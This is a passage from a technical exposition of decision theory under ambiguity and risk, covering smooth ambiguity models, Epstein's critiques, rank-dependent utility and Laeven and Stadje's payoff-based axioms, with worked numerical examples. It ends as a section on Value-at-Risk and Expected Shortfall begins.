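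Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, do without second-order acts. They study identifiable models, meaning that knowing the state would almost surely reveal which model was right. For an urn, this holds if the state lists both the colour drawn and the urn's composition, provided someone can open the urn afterwards. For repeated draws, it holds because long-run frequencies reveal the odds.

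An identifiable smooth preference can also be written without reference to true models. The person has one probability π on the states but doesn't trust it, and some body of information T would make them trust it. They compute the expected utility of a bet given each possible content of T, apply g to each, and average the results under π. Denti and Pomatto cite Bruno de Finetti's example of someone who is perplexed when asked for the probability that a team will win, but readily gives one conditional on the state of the pitch and whether the star player is fit.

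T can be found from choices by applying Savage's sure-thing principle to one event at a time. An event satisfies the principle if a payoff that two bets share on the event never affects which bet is better, and the same holds for its complement. In the smooth model, V adds up terms from different compositions of the urn, so events about the composition satisfy the principle. An event such as "the ball is yellow" need not, as Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows. If g is not linear, the events that satisfy the principle are exactly the missing information T, up to events of probability zero.

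Under the main axiom, if one bet is at least as good as another conditional on every event that satisfies the sure-thing principle, it remains at least as good when the person mixes both bets, in the same proportion, with any third bet. Full independence would require this whenever one bet is at least as good as another. Under the weaker axiom, a person who prefers one bet under some hypotheses and the second under others may change their mind after mixing, because the mixture can hedge against uncertainty about which hypothesis holds.

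In outline, the proof starts from a 2014 result by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, that the events satisfying the principle are closed under complements and countable unions. Savage's theorem therefore applies to bets that depend only on these events, and it gives g and a probability. Every other bet has a counterpart that depends only on these events and is equally good conditional on each of them. The main axiom implies that the map from bets to counterparts is linear in utility, and the only such maps that are consistent with the other axioms are conditional expectations. The value of a bet is therefore the average of g over its conditional expected utilities, which is the smooth formula.

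Denti and Pomatto also prove that choices determine μ uniquely if g is not linear, and determine u and g up to the choice of zero and unit. If g is linear, choices depend only on the average model, so they cannot reveal how a person weights the individual models. If two people have the same u and the same average model, and agree on which events satisfy the sure-thing principle, the one with the more concave g is more ambiguity averse.

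This foundation requires a prior without atoms (no single model has positive weight), so an example with two equally likely models illustrates the formula but lies outside the theorem. It also makes the strong assumption that people know what information would settle their doubts. Denti and Pomatto note that a climate policymaker may have no idea what that information is, and suggest that a set of priors may be less demanding in such cases.

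### Doubting the models as well as the weights

Someone with a smooth preference doesn't know which model is right but has no doubt that one of them is. This seems optimistic for an economist or a forecaster. A person who has the fear described in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, that all the models are wrong, can first make each model robust by itself:

v_p = min over Q of { E_Q[U] + θ₁R(Q‖p) }.

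The number θ₁ measures trust in any given model, and v_p falls below U_p as trust declines. A very cautious person then takes the smallest v_p. This is the same as using an ambiguity index equal to θ₁ times the relative entropy of Q with respect to the nearest model, so it is a variational preference. A person with weights μ on the models can instead combine the values smoothly, with another parameter θ₂ for doubt about the weights:

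V = −θ₂ log E_μ[exp(−v_p/θ₂)].

The table shows how the two parameters affect the bet on red from Urn I. The urn is again equally likely to hold 30 or 70 red balls, and the state is the colour drawn. The last column applies the same θ₁ to a single model with even odds.

| | θ₂ near 0 | θ₂ = 0.5 | θ₂ = 1 | θ₂ = 3 | θ₂ infinite | Single even-odds model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ = 1 | 0.210 | 0.363 | 0.380 | 0.391 | 0.397 | 0.380 |
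| θ₁ infinite | 0.300 | 0.461 | 0.480 | 0.493 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The lower row shows the smooth model, and its first entry is maxmin expected utility. In the upper row, the entry at θ₂ = 1 equals the value of a single even-odds model. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, shows why: two entropy penalties reduce to a single one exactly when θ₁ = θ₂.

One direction takes three lines. Write θ for the common value. By the entropy duality, exp(−v_p/θ) equals E_p[exp(−U/θ)]. Averaging this over the models under μ gives the expectation of exp(−U/θ) under the average model P̄, and so

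V = −θ log E_P̄[exp(−U/θ)].

This is a multiplier preference with P̄ as its reference belief. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent noticed this direction in 2007 while studying how to estimate a hidden variable. They treated equal parameters as a special case and left open how to choose the two values.

For the converse, Hashidate treats the model and the state as one joint uncertainty. The joint baseline draws a model from μ and then a state from that model. A distorted joint distribution has its own weights ν on the models and its own probability Q_p for the states given each model. The chain rule for relative entropy splits the distance between the two:

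R(joint) = R(ν‖μ) + E_ν[R(Q_p‖p)].

Hashidate shows that the criterion is always the minimum, over joint distributions, of expected utility plus a penalty with two terms, one for the weights, multiplied by θ₂, and one for the states, multiplied by θ₁. A penalty based on a single relative entropy has only one coefficient. If the two-part penalty equals such a penalty, distorting only the weights shows that the coefficient must be θ₂, and distorting only the models shows that it must be θ₁. So θ₁ and θ₂ must be equal, unless one model has all the weight, in which case θ₂ has no effect.

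That settles the penalties, but a person with unequal parameters might still make the same choices as someone with one penalty, some compromise parameter and perhaps a different reference belief. To rule this out, Hashidate looks at small bets. The variance of a bet's utility under P̄ has a part that comes from variation within each model and a part that comes from the models disagreeing about the mean. Let B be the share due to disagreement. For small stakes, the person behaves as though they had a single parameter θ* with

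1/θ* = (1 − B)/θ₁ + B/θ₂.

The weight B depends on the bet. Hashidate's example is an investor with two equally weighted forecasts of next year's economy. One gives boom, normal and crash the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A claim that pays only in a normal year has B = 0 because both forecasts give it the same probability of paying, and the same is true of a claim that pays in either a boom or a crash. A claim that pays only in a boom has a total variance of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, of which 0.15² = 0.0225 comes from the difference between the forecasts, so B is about 0.099. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 3, θ* is 1 for the normal-year claim and 1.071 for the boom claim, so no single parameter fits both. The approximation of 1.071 is quite good, since the single parameter that reproduces the boom claim's value at full stake is 1.062.

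B varies across bets whenever there are two distinct models and at least three states. In a few special cases, such as two states or a Dirichlet prior (a standard Bayesian choice for unknown probabilities), B is the same for every bet, and small stakes can't separate θ₁ from θ₂. When B varies, an observer can work out θ₁ and θ₂ separately from the prices of bets with different B. To do this, the observer has to know which models the person has in mind, which will often be the hard part.

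Hashidate proves two further results. If the inner penalty is relative entropy and the collapse holds for every set of models and every μ, then g must be exponential with the same parameter. Replacing relative entropy with another member of the power-divergence family, which includes the Gini measure up to scale, eliminates the exponential closed form.

Applied work often uses a single penalty on the joint distribution, which is much simpler. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) does this. However, only the average model then affects value. If the draws from both of Ellsberg's urns are part of the state, a person with θ₁ = θ₂ is indifferent between the urns. Because V rises with θ₂, a person prefers the known urn only if θ₂ is below θ₁, and prefers the unknown one if θ₂ is above θ₁, as the 0.391 in the table illustrates.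 A modeller can avoid this by treating the draw from Urn II as a known-odds lottery, which keeps its value of 0.5. But then θ₁ applies to one urn and not the other, and it produces much of the effect that people usually attribute to ambiguity about the composition.

### Epstein's two thought experiments

The best-known criticism of the smooth model concerns the separation of μ from g. *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) considers an urn with three balls, one red and the others blue or green. The colours of those two depend on a draw from a second urn, which holds one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g in unknown numbers. Drawing r gives the first urn one ball of each colour, drawing b gives it two blue balls, and drawing g gives it two green balls.

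People can bet on the colour or on the label. The label urn is an Ellsberg three-colour urn, so anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices about colours should presumably make them about labels. If anything, the effect should be stronger, because the chance of blue is at least 1/9 while the chance of label b could be zero. But if the state is the colour, a bet on the label is a bet on which model is right. Klibanoff and colleagues assume expected utility for such bets, which rules out Ellsberg's choices about labels.

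Epstein then compares two cases. In both, the label urn contains 90 balls, 30 of them labeled r. In the second, the person also learns that there are at least 20 balls with each of the other labels. This extra information should make a bet on blue more attractive. By symmetry, however, μ gives each label a probability of one third in both cases, so the model can fit the change only if g changes. If g changes with the information, it isn't a stable taste. Epstein concludes that economists have no justification for measuring g in urn experiments and then using it to explain asset prices, as several had done.

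Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's state space is too small, because no event in a state space of three colours expresses what the person knows about the label urn. They let the state be the pair of label and colour. They also use six balls in the label urn, two of them r, so there can be 0 to 4 b balls, which gives five models. For a numerical check, we give the five models equal weight and use exponential g with θ = 0.2.

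| Bet | Value |
|---|---|
| Red, or label r | 0.333 |
| Blue | 0.275 |
| Label b | 0.211 |
| Blue, after learning that there is at least one b and one g | 0.313 |

Ellsberg's preference for the known chance now appears for both colours and labels, and it is stronger for labels. The new information rules out two of the five models, which raises the value of blue without changing g. This answers the objection about separation.

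Epstein foresaw the larger state space and objected that it makes the assumption about second-order acts impossible to refute, at least when the label urn exists only in the person's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the assumption is testable when the urns are physical, and that the modeller should choose the state space from the available information before seeing any choices. I think this answers only part of the objection. The model now imposes the sure-thing principle on bets about the composition of the label urn, so a person who made three-colour choices about that composition would again contradict the model, and the modeller would need to enlarge the state space again. The model does permit caution about these bets, since with a concave g a bet on an event with weight ½ is worth less than a known even chance, but it excludes violations of the sure-thing principle at the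 top level. Denti and Pomatto weaken the objection by letting choices, rather than the modeller, determine where that level is.

Epstein also argues that the smooth model implies a failure to reduce compound lotteries. Suppose a person is told that μ is the true distribution of labels. In his view, the person's beliefs and tastes should not change, so they would still avoid blue even though every probability is now known. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the announcement does change beliefs, because it tells the person the composition of the label urn. One model then has all the weight, so g has no effect.

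The other thought experiment shows a difference between the smooth model and maxmin expected utility. Two urns each contain 50 balls, red or blue, in unknown proportions that unconnected people chose separately. One bet pays if the ball from urn 1 is red, and another pays if the ball from urn 2 is red. Epstein thinks a coin toss between these bets is no better than either alone, because neither hedges the other. But an ambiguity-averse person should strictly prefer a known 50% chance of winning to a coin toss between betting on red from urn 2 and betting on blue from urn 1. Epstein proves that no smooth preference with concave g can combine that strict preference with indifference, at all stakes, between the first coin toss and either of its bets alone. Maxmin expected utility can.

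Klibanoff and colleagues argue that the coin toss, like a diversified portfolio, is valuable because it halves the exposure to each urn. Suppose each urn independently has a 30% or 70% share of red, equally likely, and θ = 0.1. In the smooth model, one bet is worth 0.3675 and the coin toss 0.413, because the two urns are unlikely to both be bad. Under multiple priors, with every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 allowed separately for each urn, the bet and the coin toss are both worth 0.3, since the worst case has both urns at 30%. Epstein replies that a taste for this spreading would exist even if μ were known, so it reflects a failure to reduce compound lotteries rather than ambiguity aversion.

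Neither intuition seems decisive to me, but the disagreement is about behaviour, so an experiment can address it. Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018) designed one around this hedge. In an early version of the work, which Klibanoff and colleagues cite, they found that strict ambiguity aversion goes with a preference for the coin toss.

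## Axioms stated on random variables

Models with sets of priors, models with penalties on beliefs and the smooth model all use expected utility for known odds, so none of them allows Allais's choices. Laeven and Stadje keep the worst-case treatment of unknown odds but mix payoffs instead of probabilities. Mixing two bets in their sense means holding a share of both, rather than tossing a coin to decide which one to hold. Payoff mixing comes from two theories of the 1980s that weight known probabilities.

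### Weighting known probabilities

Expected utility attributes caution about risk to the curvature of u. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, remarks that this explanation disappoints most people when they first hear it, because u seems to describe how much they value money rather than how they feel about risk. Menahem Yaari called attitudes to money and to risk "horses of different colors". Transforming the probabilities is a direct way to represent the attitude to risk.

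If each payoff gets a weight ψ(p) that depends on its own probability p, lowering a payoff can raise the lottery's value. Suppose ψ(p) = p². A lottery that pays $100 or $99 with even odds is then worth ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 99 = $49.75, while a sure $99 is worth $99, although the lottery never pays less. As the $100 payoff falls toward $99, the lottery's value falls gradually. When both payoffs are $99, they count as one payoff with probability 1, and the value jumps to $99.

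Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, avoided this by weighting the probability of doing at least so well. (The original axioms needed a minor modification, which Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, supplied.) Let ψ be a continuous, non-decreasing function with ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(1) = 1. The weighted integral of a bet v with known odds P is

∫ v dν_ψ = ∫ from −∞ to 0 of (ψ(P[v > t]) − 1) dt + ∫ from 0 to ∞ of ψ(P[v > t]) dt.

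If no payoff is negative, the first term is zero, and the second adds up the weighted chance of receiving each successive dollar. If ψ(p) = p, the result is the average payoff.

Suppose a lottery pays $100, $60 or $20, again with ψ(p) = p². The weight on each payoff is ψ of the probability of receiving at least that payoff, minus ψ of the probability of receiving more.

| Payoff | Probability | Chance of at least this much | ψ of that chance | Weight |
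|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| $60 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| $20 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The weighted integral is 4 + 12.60 + 15 = $31.60, compared with an average payoff of $48. Adding the payoffs in layers gives the same answer, with $20 received for certain, the next $40 weighted by 0.25 and the last $40 by 0.04. The weights always sum to one, so a sure $99 is worth $99, and a lottery that pays $100 or $99 is worth more than $99. A convex ψ such as p² is pessimistic because it moves weight towards the worst payoffs.

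Yaari's dual theory ranks lotteries by the weighted integral of money. It transforms probabilities and is linear in money, while expected utility does the reverse. Yaari thought linearity in money especially suitable for a profit-maximising firm. Quiggin's rank-dependent utility transforms both money and probabilities, using the weighted integral of u(v).

Rank-dependent utility allows Allais's choices of A over B and D over C. With ψ(p) = p² and u(0) = 0, lottery A is worth u(100) and lottery B is worth 0.01 u(500) + 0.9701 u(100), so A is better if the ratio u(500)/u(100) is less than 2.99. Lottery C is worth 0.0121 u(100) and D is worth 0.01 u(500), so D is better if the ratio is more than 1.21. Square-root utility gives a ratio of 2.24, which satisfies both conditions. Expected utility would require the ratio to be both below and above 1.1. Linear utility gives a ratio of 5, which is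 too high for ψ(p) = p² but not for ψ(p) = p³. Abdellaoui (2002) shows in *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem* that, in general, the person must care more about raising the chance of winning from 0.99 to 1 than from 0.10 to 0.11.

Wakker (1994) describes a weakness of the theory in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*. The weights change abruptly when payoffs change rank. In the three-payoff lottery with linear utility, each extra dollar on the middle payoff adds 21 cents to the value until that payoff reaches $100. Above $100, it is the best payoff and each extra dollar adds only 9 cents. Wakker considers such a jump ad hoc, and so at best an approximation.

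### Why mix payoffs

Yaari replaced independence with an axiom about adding or averaging payoffs. Such an axiom needs a restriction because payoffs can hedge one another. For a person with linear utility and ψ(p) = p², a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads is worth $25, and so is a bet that pays $100 on tails. If the person also receives $100 on heads, the first bet becomes $200 on heads, worth $50, and the second becomes a sure $100.

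Yaari's dual independence axiom therefore concerns only comonotonic bets. If v is at least as good as v′, and r is comonotonic with both, then αv + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αv′ + (1 − α)r. A person's preferences satisfy this axiom, along with weak order, neutrality, continuity and dominance, if and only if the person ranks lotteries by a weighted integral. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) states the same axiom for distributions, by averaging two lotteries' payoffs at each percentile. *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) shows that the two forms are equivalent. The restriction to comonotonic bets doesn't exclude any pair of lotteries, because a modeller can always rebuild the two so that both pay most on the same draws.

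A person who weights probabilities treats coin tosses differently. The person above finds a sure $25 as good as an even chance of $100. Tossing a coin to choose between these two options gives $100 with probability ¼, $25 with probability ½ and nothing with probability ¼, which is worth only $18.75 to this person. Wakker proved that, under rank-dependent utility, people are averse to probability mixtures in this way exactly when ψ is convex.

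Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom requires a coin toss between two equally good lotteries to be at least as good as either one. A person who is pessimistic about known odds may prefer either lottery to the toss, and so violate an axiom meant for unknown odds. This seems a good reason to define ambiguity aversion in terms of payoffs. Laeven and Stadje add that diversification is common in finance and insurance, and that it hedges ambiguity by securing wealth, while a coin toss replaces ambiguity with chance.

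### Finding the halfway point

If utility is curved, averaging dollars mixes the attitude to ambiguity with the attitude to money. Half the bet on red from Urn I plus half the bet on black pays a sure $50. A person with concave utility would prefer that to either bet even if they were certain that the urn was half red. To separate the two attitudes, Laeven and Stadje average utilities instead. Because an axiom can refer only to choices, they must first use the person's choices to find which amount lies halfway between two others in utility.

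Under expected utility, the amount halfway in utility between $0 and $100 is the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of $100. This generally fails under probability weighting. With square-root utility and ψ(p) = p², the halfway amount is $25, but an even chance of $100 is worth $6.25.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues, in *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*, found a method that works in both cases. Let (x, z) be a bet on a possibly biased coin that pays x on heads and a smaller amount z on tails. Suppose the person values this bet at ρu(x) + (1 − ρ)u(z), for some weight ρ between 0 and 1.

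1. Pick a candidate y between $0 and $100.
2. Find the certainty equivalents of (100, y) and of (y, 0).
3. Construct a new bet that pays the first certainty equivalent on heads and the second on tails.
4. Compare it with (100, 0). If the new bet is better, y is too high, and if it is worse, y is too low. Adjust y until the two are equally good.

The new bet is worth ρ²u(100) + 2ρ(1 − ρ)u(y) + (1 − ρ)²u(0). Setting this equal to ρu(100) + (1 − ρ)u(0) and dividing by ρ(1 − ρ) gives 2u(y) = u(100) + u(0). The weight ρ cancels, so y is the same for every coin and can be found without knowing ψ. For the person above, with a fair coin, a candidate y of $50 gives certainty equivalents of $60.89 and $3.13. The bet built from them is worth $10.74, which is more than $6.25. At $25 the certainty equivalents are $39.06 and $1.56, and the new bet is worth exactly $6.25.

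Repeating the procedure between $25 and $100 gives $56.25, which has three quarters of the utility of $100. Further halving of the utility intervals approximates any other weight. In each contingency, the utility mixture αv ⊕ (1 − α)v′ then pays the amount whose utility is the weighted average of the utilities of what v and v′ pay.

Laeven and Stadje extend this to addition. An amount y is the double of x if x lies halfway between $0 and y, so here the double of $25 is $100. The sum v ⊕ r is the double of the half-and-half mixture of v and r. With u(0) = 0, the utility of v ⊕ r is the utility of v plus the utility of r, so $25 ⊕ $100 is $225. If utility is linear, ⊕ is ordinary addition. If utility is bounded, some amounts have no double, so the axioms about sums apply only where the sums exist.

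The method assumed the formula ρu(x) + (1 − ρ)u(z) for two-outcome bets. Laeven and Stadje derive it from binary comonotonic independence (A8), an axiom that Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci introduced in 2001. Let v, v′ and r be objective bets that are comonotonic with one another and whose two payoffs depend on the same event. The bet r must either pay no more than v and v′ in both contingencies or pay no less than them in both. Let B be another event with known odds, and let w be the bet obtained from v by replacing each payoff with the certainty equivalent of receiving that payoff if B occurs and r's corresponding payoff otherwise. Let w′ be obtained from v′ in the same way. If v is at least as good as v′, A8 requires w to be at least as good as w′.

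To see why rank-dependent utility satisfies this, suppose r never pays more than v or v′. B is then always the better side of the small bets, so it has the same weight β in all of them. The bet made from v has utility βu(v) + (1 − β)u(r) in each contingency. Because v and r are comonotonic, its value is β times the value of v plus 1 − β times the value of r. The same holds for v′, so the ranking cannot change. If the payoffs of r lay between those of v and v′, B could have different weights in the two bets. The full theorem, which *Preference for Verifiability* (2025) restates, is that A8 together with dominance, continuity and some milder conditions is equivalent to the two-outcome formula.

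### Axioms for unknown odds

Dual ambiguity aversion (A6) replaces uncertainty aversion. It requires that if two riskless bets v and v′ are equally good, then αv ⊕ (1 − α)v′ is at least as good as either. For example, suppose the state is the colour drawn from Urn I, and the person has square-root utility and priors for red from 0.4 to 0.6. The bets on red and on black are each worth 4 in utility, or $16, while their half-and-half utility mixture pays $25 whichever colour comes up. Because the mixture averages utilities, curvature in u cannot explain the preference for it.

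The older axiom applies to all bets, while A6 applies only to riskless ones. If A6 covered all bets, it would also restrict attitudes to known odds. For example, a person with linear utility and the optimistic weighting ψ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² values a bet paying $100 on heads of a fair coin at $75, and the same bet on tails at $75. Half of each bet pays a sure $50, which this person likes less, though no ambiguity is involved. A6 doesn't cover such bets, so ψ can take any shape, including the inverse S that experiments often find.

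The restriction can also reverse Ellsberg's pattern. If the person with priors from 0.4 to 0.6 has ψ(p) = p², an even chance from Urn II is worth $6.25, and they would rather bet on Urn I. The weighting lowers the value of Urn II's known odds but doesn't affect a bet on the colour, which is riskless given the state. If the state is instead the number of red balls, and the person thinks it lies between 40 and 60, the weighting applies to both urns. The bet on red is then worth only $2.56, so the person prefers Urn II, as in Ellsberg's pattern.

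Laeven and Stadje use an example with four urns to show why imposing Yaari's independence axiom on all bets, ambiguous or not, would be too strong. Urns A and B hold 25 balls each, and together they contain 25 red and 25 black. Urns C and D also hold 25 each, but together contain 30 red and 20 black. Nobody knows how the colours are divided within each pair. Someone draws a random number from 1 to 25, and a bet on an urn pays $100 if the number is no larger than the number of red balls in that urn. All these bets pay on low numbers, so they are comonotonic.

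A person would typically prefer the bet on C to the bet on A, because C and D have more red balls between them than A and B. But suppose the person also receives the bet on B. If a is the share of red balls in A, the share in B is 1 − a, so the bets on A and B together pay $100 on average whatever a is, and they pay at least $100 with a probability of max(a, 1 − a), which is never below one half. The contents of C and B have no such connection. There is only the weak guarantee that C contains at least 5 red balls, because D has room for only 25 of the 30.

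Suppose the person has linear utility, thinks that A contains 10 to 15 red balls and C contains 12 to 18, and values each bet by its worst case. B then also contains 10 to 15. The table gives the value of each bet without probability weighting and with ψ(p) = p².

| Bets held | ψ(p) = p | ψ(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| C | $48 | $23.04 |
| A | $40 | $16.00 |
| C and B | $88 | $39.04 |
| A and B | $100 | $50.08 |
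| C and a known 40% chance | $88 | $39.04 |
| A and a known 40% chance | $80 | $32.00 |

Adding the bet on B reverses the ranking. This bet hedges across states, because B is good in the states where A is bad, but it doesn't hedge either bet within any state. Adding a known 40% chance of $100, which pays if the random number is at most 10, does not reverse the ranking.

Weak certainty dual independence (A7) therefore requires the added bet to be objective. If v is at least as good as v′, and r is an objective bet comonotonic with both, then v ⊕ r is at least as good as v′ ⊕ r. Weighted integrals add for comonotonic bets, so r raises the value of the lottery by the same amount in every state. Like weak certainty independence, A7 thus ensures that an equal gain of utility in every state leaves the ranking unchanged. When v and v′ are also objective, A7 is Yaari's axiom in units of utility,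 which is the source of ψ. In the older theories, the corresponding axiom reduces to ordinary independence for objective bets.

Certainty dual independence (A7°) is stronger than A7. It requires that v be at least as good as v′ if and only if αv ⊕ (1 − α)r is at least as good as αv′ ⊕ (1 − α)r, for every weight α. If r is a sure $0, shrinking all utilities in the same proportion therefore never changes a ranking. The entropy penalty satisfies A7 but not A7°, because it reduces the value of a bet by a smaller proportion when the stake is smaller. A7 leads to a theory with an ambiguity index, and A7° leads to one with a set of priors.

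| Older axiom, on probability mixtures | New axiom, on payoffs | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty aversion: a coin toss between two equally good bets is at least as good as either | A6: a utility mixture of two equally good riskless bets is at least as good as either | A6 does not restrict attitudes to known odds |
| Weak certainty independence: replacing the objective bet in a mixture, at the same weight, preserves the ranking | A7: adding a comonotonic objective bet preserves the ranking | With known odds, A7 allows probability weighting |
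| Certainty independence: mixing with an objective bet, at any weight, preserves the ranking | A7°: utility mixing with a comonotonic objective bet, at any weight, preserves the ranking | The same difference as for A7 |
| None needed, because independence for known odds gives u | A8: binary comonotonic independence | Utility has to come from two-outcome bets |

The new approach has its greatest disadvantage in the last row. To test A8 directly, experimenters would ask people for certainty equivalents and then offer them bets that pay those amounts, so any error in the first answers would carry over to the next. The approach also requires a continuous range of payoffs, which suits money better than cars or houses. Abdellaoui avoids this requirement for known odds by comparing changes in probability, such as 0.10 to 0.11 and 0.99 to 1. The axiom is that such comparisons never reverse when the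 other payoffs and probabilities change, and experimenters can test it with lotteries that have only three payoffs.

Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, also state axioms on money payoffs but use a single stage, in which some events have known probabilities and others don't. Their regularity axioms ensure that every event has a matching probability, the known chance that a person finds equally good to bet on. The theory then applies a weighting function to these probabilities. If red from Urn I has a matching probability of 0.4, the weighting p² reduces it to 0.16, while Urn II's even chance falls to 0.25. Since the weighting applies to both urns, the theory preserves Ellsberg's pattern even if the state is the colour drawn.

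## The rank-dependent representation theorem and its reach

A ranking of bets satisfies the five shared conditions and the payoff axioms A6, A7 and A8 if and only if it orders bets by

V = min over Q of { E_Q[J] + c(Q) }, where J(w) = ∫ u(v) dν_ψ.

This is the main theorem of Laeven and Stadje. J(w) is the rank-dependent utility of the lottery that the bet yields in state w, where u is increasing and continuous, and ψ is continuous and non-decreasing. Variational preferences have the same form, with the same conditions on the ambiguity index c, but use expected utility U(w) instead of J(w).

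If the stronger axiom A7° replaces A7, c takes only the values 0 and infinity, so V is the minimum of E_Q[J] over a closed convex set of priors.

Choices determine ψ uniquely, and u up to the choice of zero and unit. For a given u, the smallest index again equals the most by which the person values any riskless bet above its expected utility under Q. The axioms apply to bets with finitely many payoffs, but a ranking that satisfies them extends uniquely to all bounded bets.

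Suppose that Urn I contains either 30 or 70 red balls, that the state is the composition, and that the reference belief gives each composition probability ½. Let u(x) = √x/10, so that winning $100 has utility 1, let ψ(p) = p², and let c be 0.1 times relative entropy. For a $100 bet on red, J is 0.09 with 30 red balls and 0.49 with 70. V is 0.1575, which is the utility of a sure $2.48. Changing one or two parts of the theory gives earlier theories.

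| Change | Resulting theory | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rank-dependent utility with an ambiguity index | $2.48 |
| ψ(p) = p | Variational preferences | $13.51 |
| u(x) = x/100 | Yaari's dual theory with an ambiguity index | $15.75 |
| c zero for every Q | Rank-dependent utility with a set of priors | $0.81 |
| c zero for every Q, ψ(p) = p | Maxmin expected utility | $9.00 |
| c infinite except at the reference belief | Rank-dependent utility with a single belief | $8.41 |
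| c infinite except at the reference belief, ψ(p) = p | Expected utility | $25.00 |

For an objective bet, J is the same in every state and the smallest penalty is zero, so V is Quiggin's rank-dependent utility, or Yaari's weighted integral if u is linear. The smooth model fits this representation only if g is linear or exponential, the same condition as for variational preferences.

The values in the first three rows come from the entropy duality formula, with J in place of U:

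V = −θ log E_P′[exp(−J/θ)].

Laeven and Stadje print the minus sign inside the weighted integral. This makes no difference if ψ(p) = p, but otherwise it makes a pessimistic agent optimistic. With ψ(p) = p², an even chance of winning 1 would be worth 0.75 instead of 0.25.

The person in the example values an even chance from Urn II at 0.25, or $6.25. If they were not concerned about ambiguity, they would prefer Urn I, because a convex ψ makes the average of 0.09 and 0.49 exceed 0.25. Their choices follow Ellsberg's pattern only if θ is below about 0.49, so that caution about the unknown odds outweighs this effect.

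### From the axioms to the formula

Axiom A8 yields the utility function u before the main proof begins, so Laeven and Stadje can describe every bet by its utilities, x = u(v), with u(0) = 0. The operation ⊕ then becomes ordinary addition, and comonotonic bets stay comonotonic because u is increasing. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for linear utility, provided all sums stay within the range of u.

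Let I(x) be the sure utility that is as good as x, and let r be an objective bet comonotonic with x. Since x is as good as I(x), A7 implies that x + r is as good as I(x) + r. Since r is as good as I(r), adding the constant I(x) to both shows that I(x) + r is as good as I(x) + I(r). Therefore

I(x + r) = I(x) + I(r).

If r is a constant k, this gives I(x + k) = I(x) + k. If x is r, it gives I(2r) = 2I(r), and repeating the argument and using continuity gives I(λr) = λI(r) for every positive λ. The doubling argument doesn't work for an ambiguous bet, because A7 doesn't cover adding one, so the penalty can matter more at some stakes than at others.

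For objective bets, the next step is the theorem that Yaari (1987) proved in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*. Let G(p) be the payoff that a bet reaches or exceeds with probability p. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, G falls from at most 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1. We can therefore read G(p) as the chance that a second lottery, whose prizes are probabilities, pays more than p. Averaging the payoffs of comonotonic bets averages their G functions, so A7 becomes von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom for these second lotteries. Their theorem then gives a utility function for the prizes, which is ψ.

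The earlier lottery pays $100, $60 or $20 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With payoffs measured in hundreds of dollars, G drops by 0.4 at p = 0.2, by 0.4 at p = 0.5 and by 0.2 at p = 1. The mirror-image lottery therefore has prizes 0.2, 0.5 and 1, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With utility ψ(p) = p², its expected utility is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.316, or $31.60, the same as the weighted integral.

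For riskless bets, A6 and the rule for adding constants make I concave, as in the multiple-priors proof. Decision theorists call an increasing function that satisfies this rule for constants a niveloid, while in finance the same object is a monetary risk measure, as *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics* (2023) notes. Let c(Q) be the largest value of I(x) − E_Q[x] over riskless bets, so that I(x) is at most E_Q[x] + c(Q) for every Q. For any particular x, a linear function that touches I at x from above gives a Q for which equality holds. As before, this function is an expectation under some Q, but now with a constant added, which is c(Q). This proves the formula for riskless bets.

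Monotonicity joins the two halves of the proof. Replacing the lottery in each state w of a bet with its certainty equivalent J(w) gives a riskless bet that is as good as the original in every state. By monotonicity, the two bets are equally good overall, so applying the riskless formula to J gives the theorem.

Under A7°, multiplying any bet by λ > 0 multiplies its value by λ. If the person values x above its expectation under Q, the gap for λx is therefore λ times as large. The penalty on Q is the largest such gap, so it is either 0 or infinite, and the penalties reduce to the set of priors whose penalty is 0.

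The converse, that every such formula satisfies the axioms, has a flaw as printed. Suppose ψ is flat between 0.3 and 0.4. The person is then indifferent between a 30% and a 40% chance of winning, but dominance (A4) requires a strict preference for 40%. So the printed axioms require ψ to be strictly increasing, while the theorem requires only that it be non-decreasing. Galichon and Henry (2021), in *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks*, restate Yaari's theorem with the same mismatch. The Experimental Economics Center's summary on EconPort, *The Dual Theory*, avoids it by stating dominance without a strict part. Laeven and Stadje's proof uses strict dominance only between sure sums, so limiting the strict part of dominance to sure sums would repair the theorem.

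### Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall

This repair matters because Laeven and Stadje present their theory as a foundation for the risk measures that banks and regulators use to set capital reserves. Value-at-Risk at level λ is the smallest amount of capital that covers the loss with probability at least 1 − λ. Expected Shortfall at level λ is the average of Value-at-Risk over all levels from 0 to λ, which is the average loss in the worst λ share of cases.

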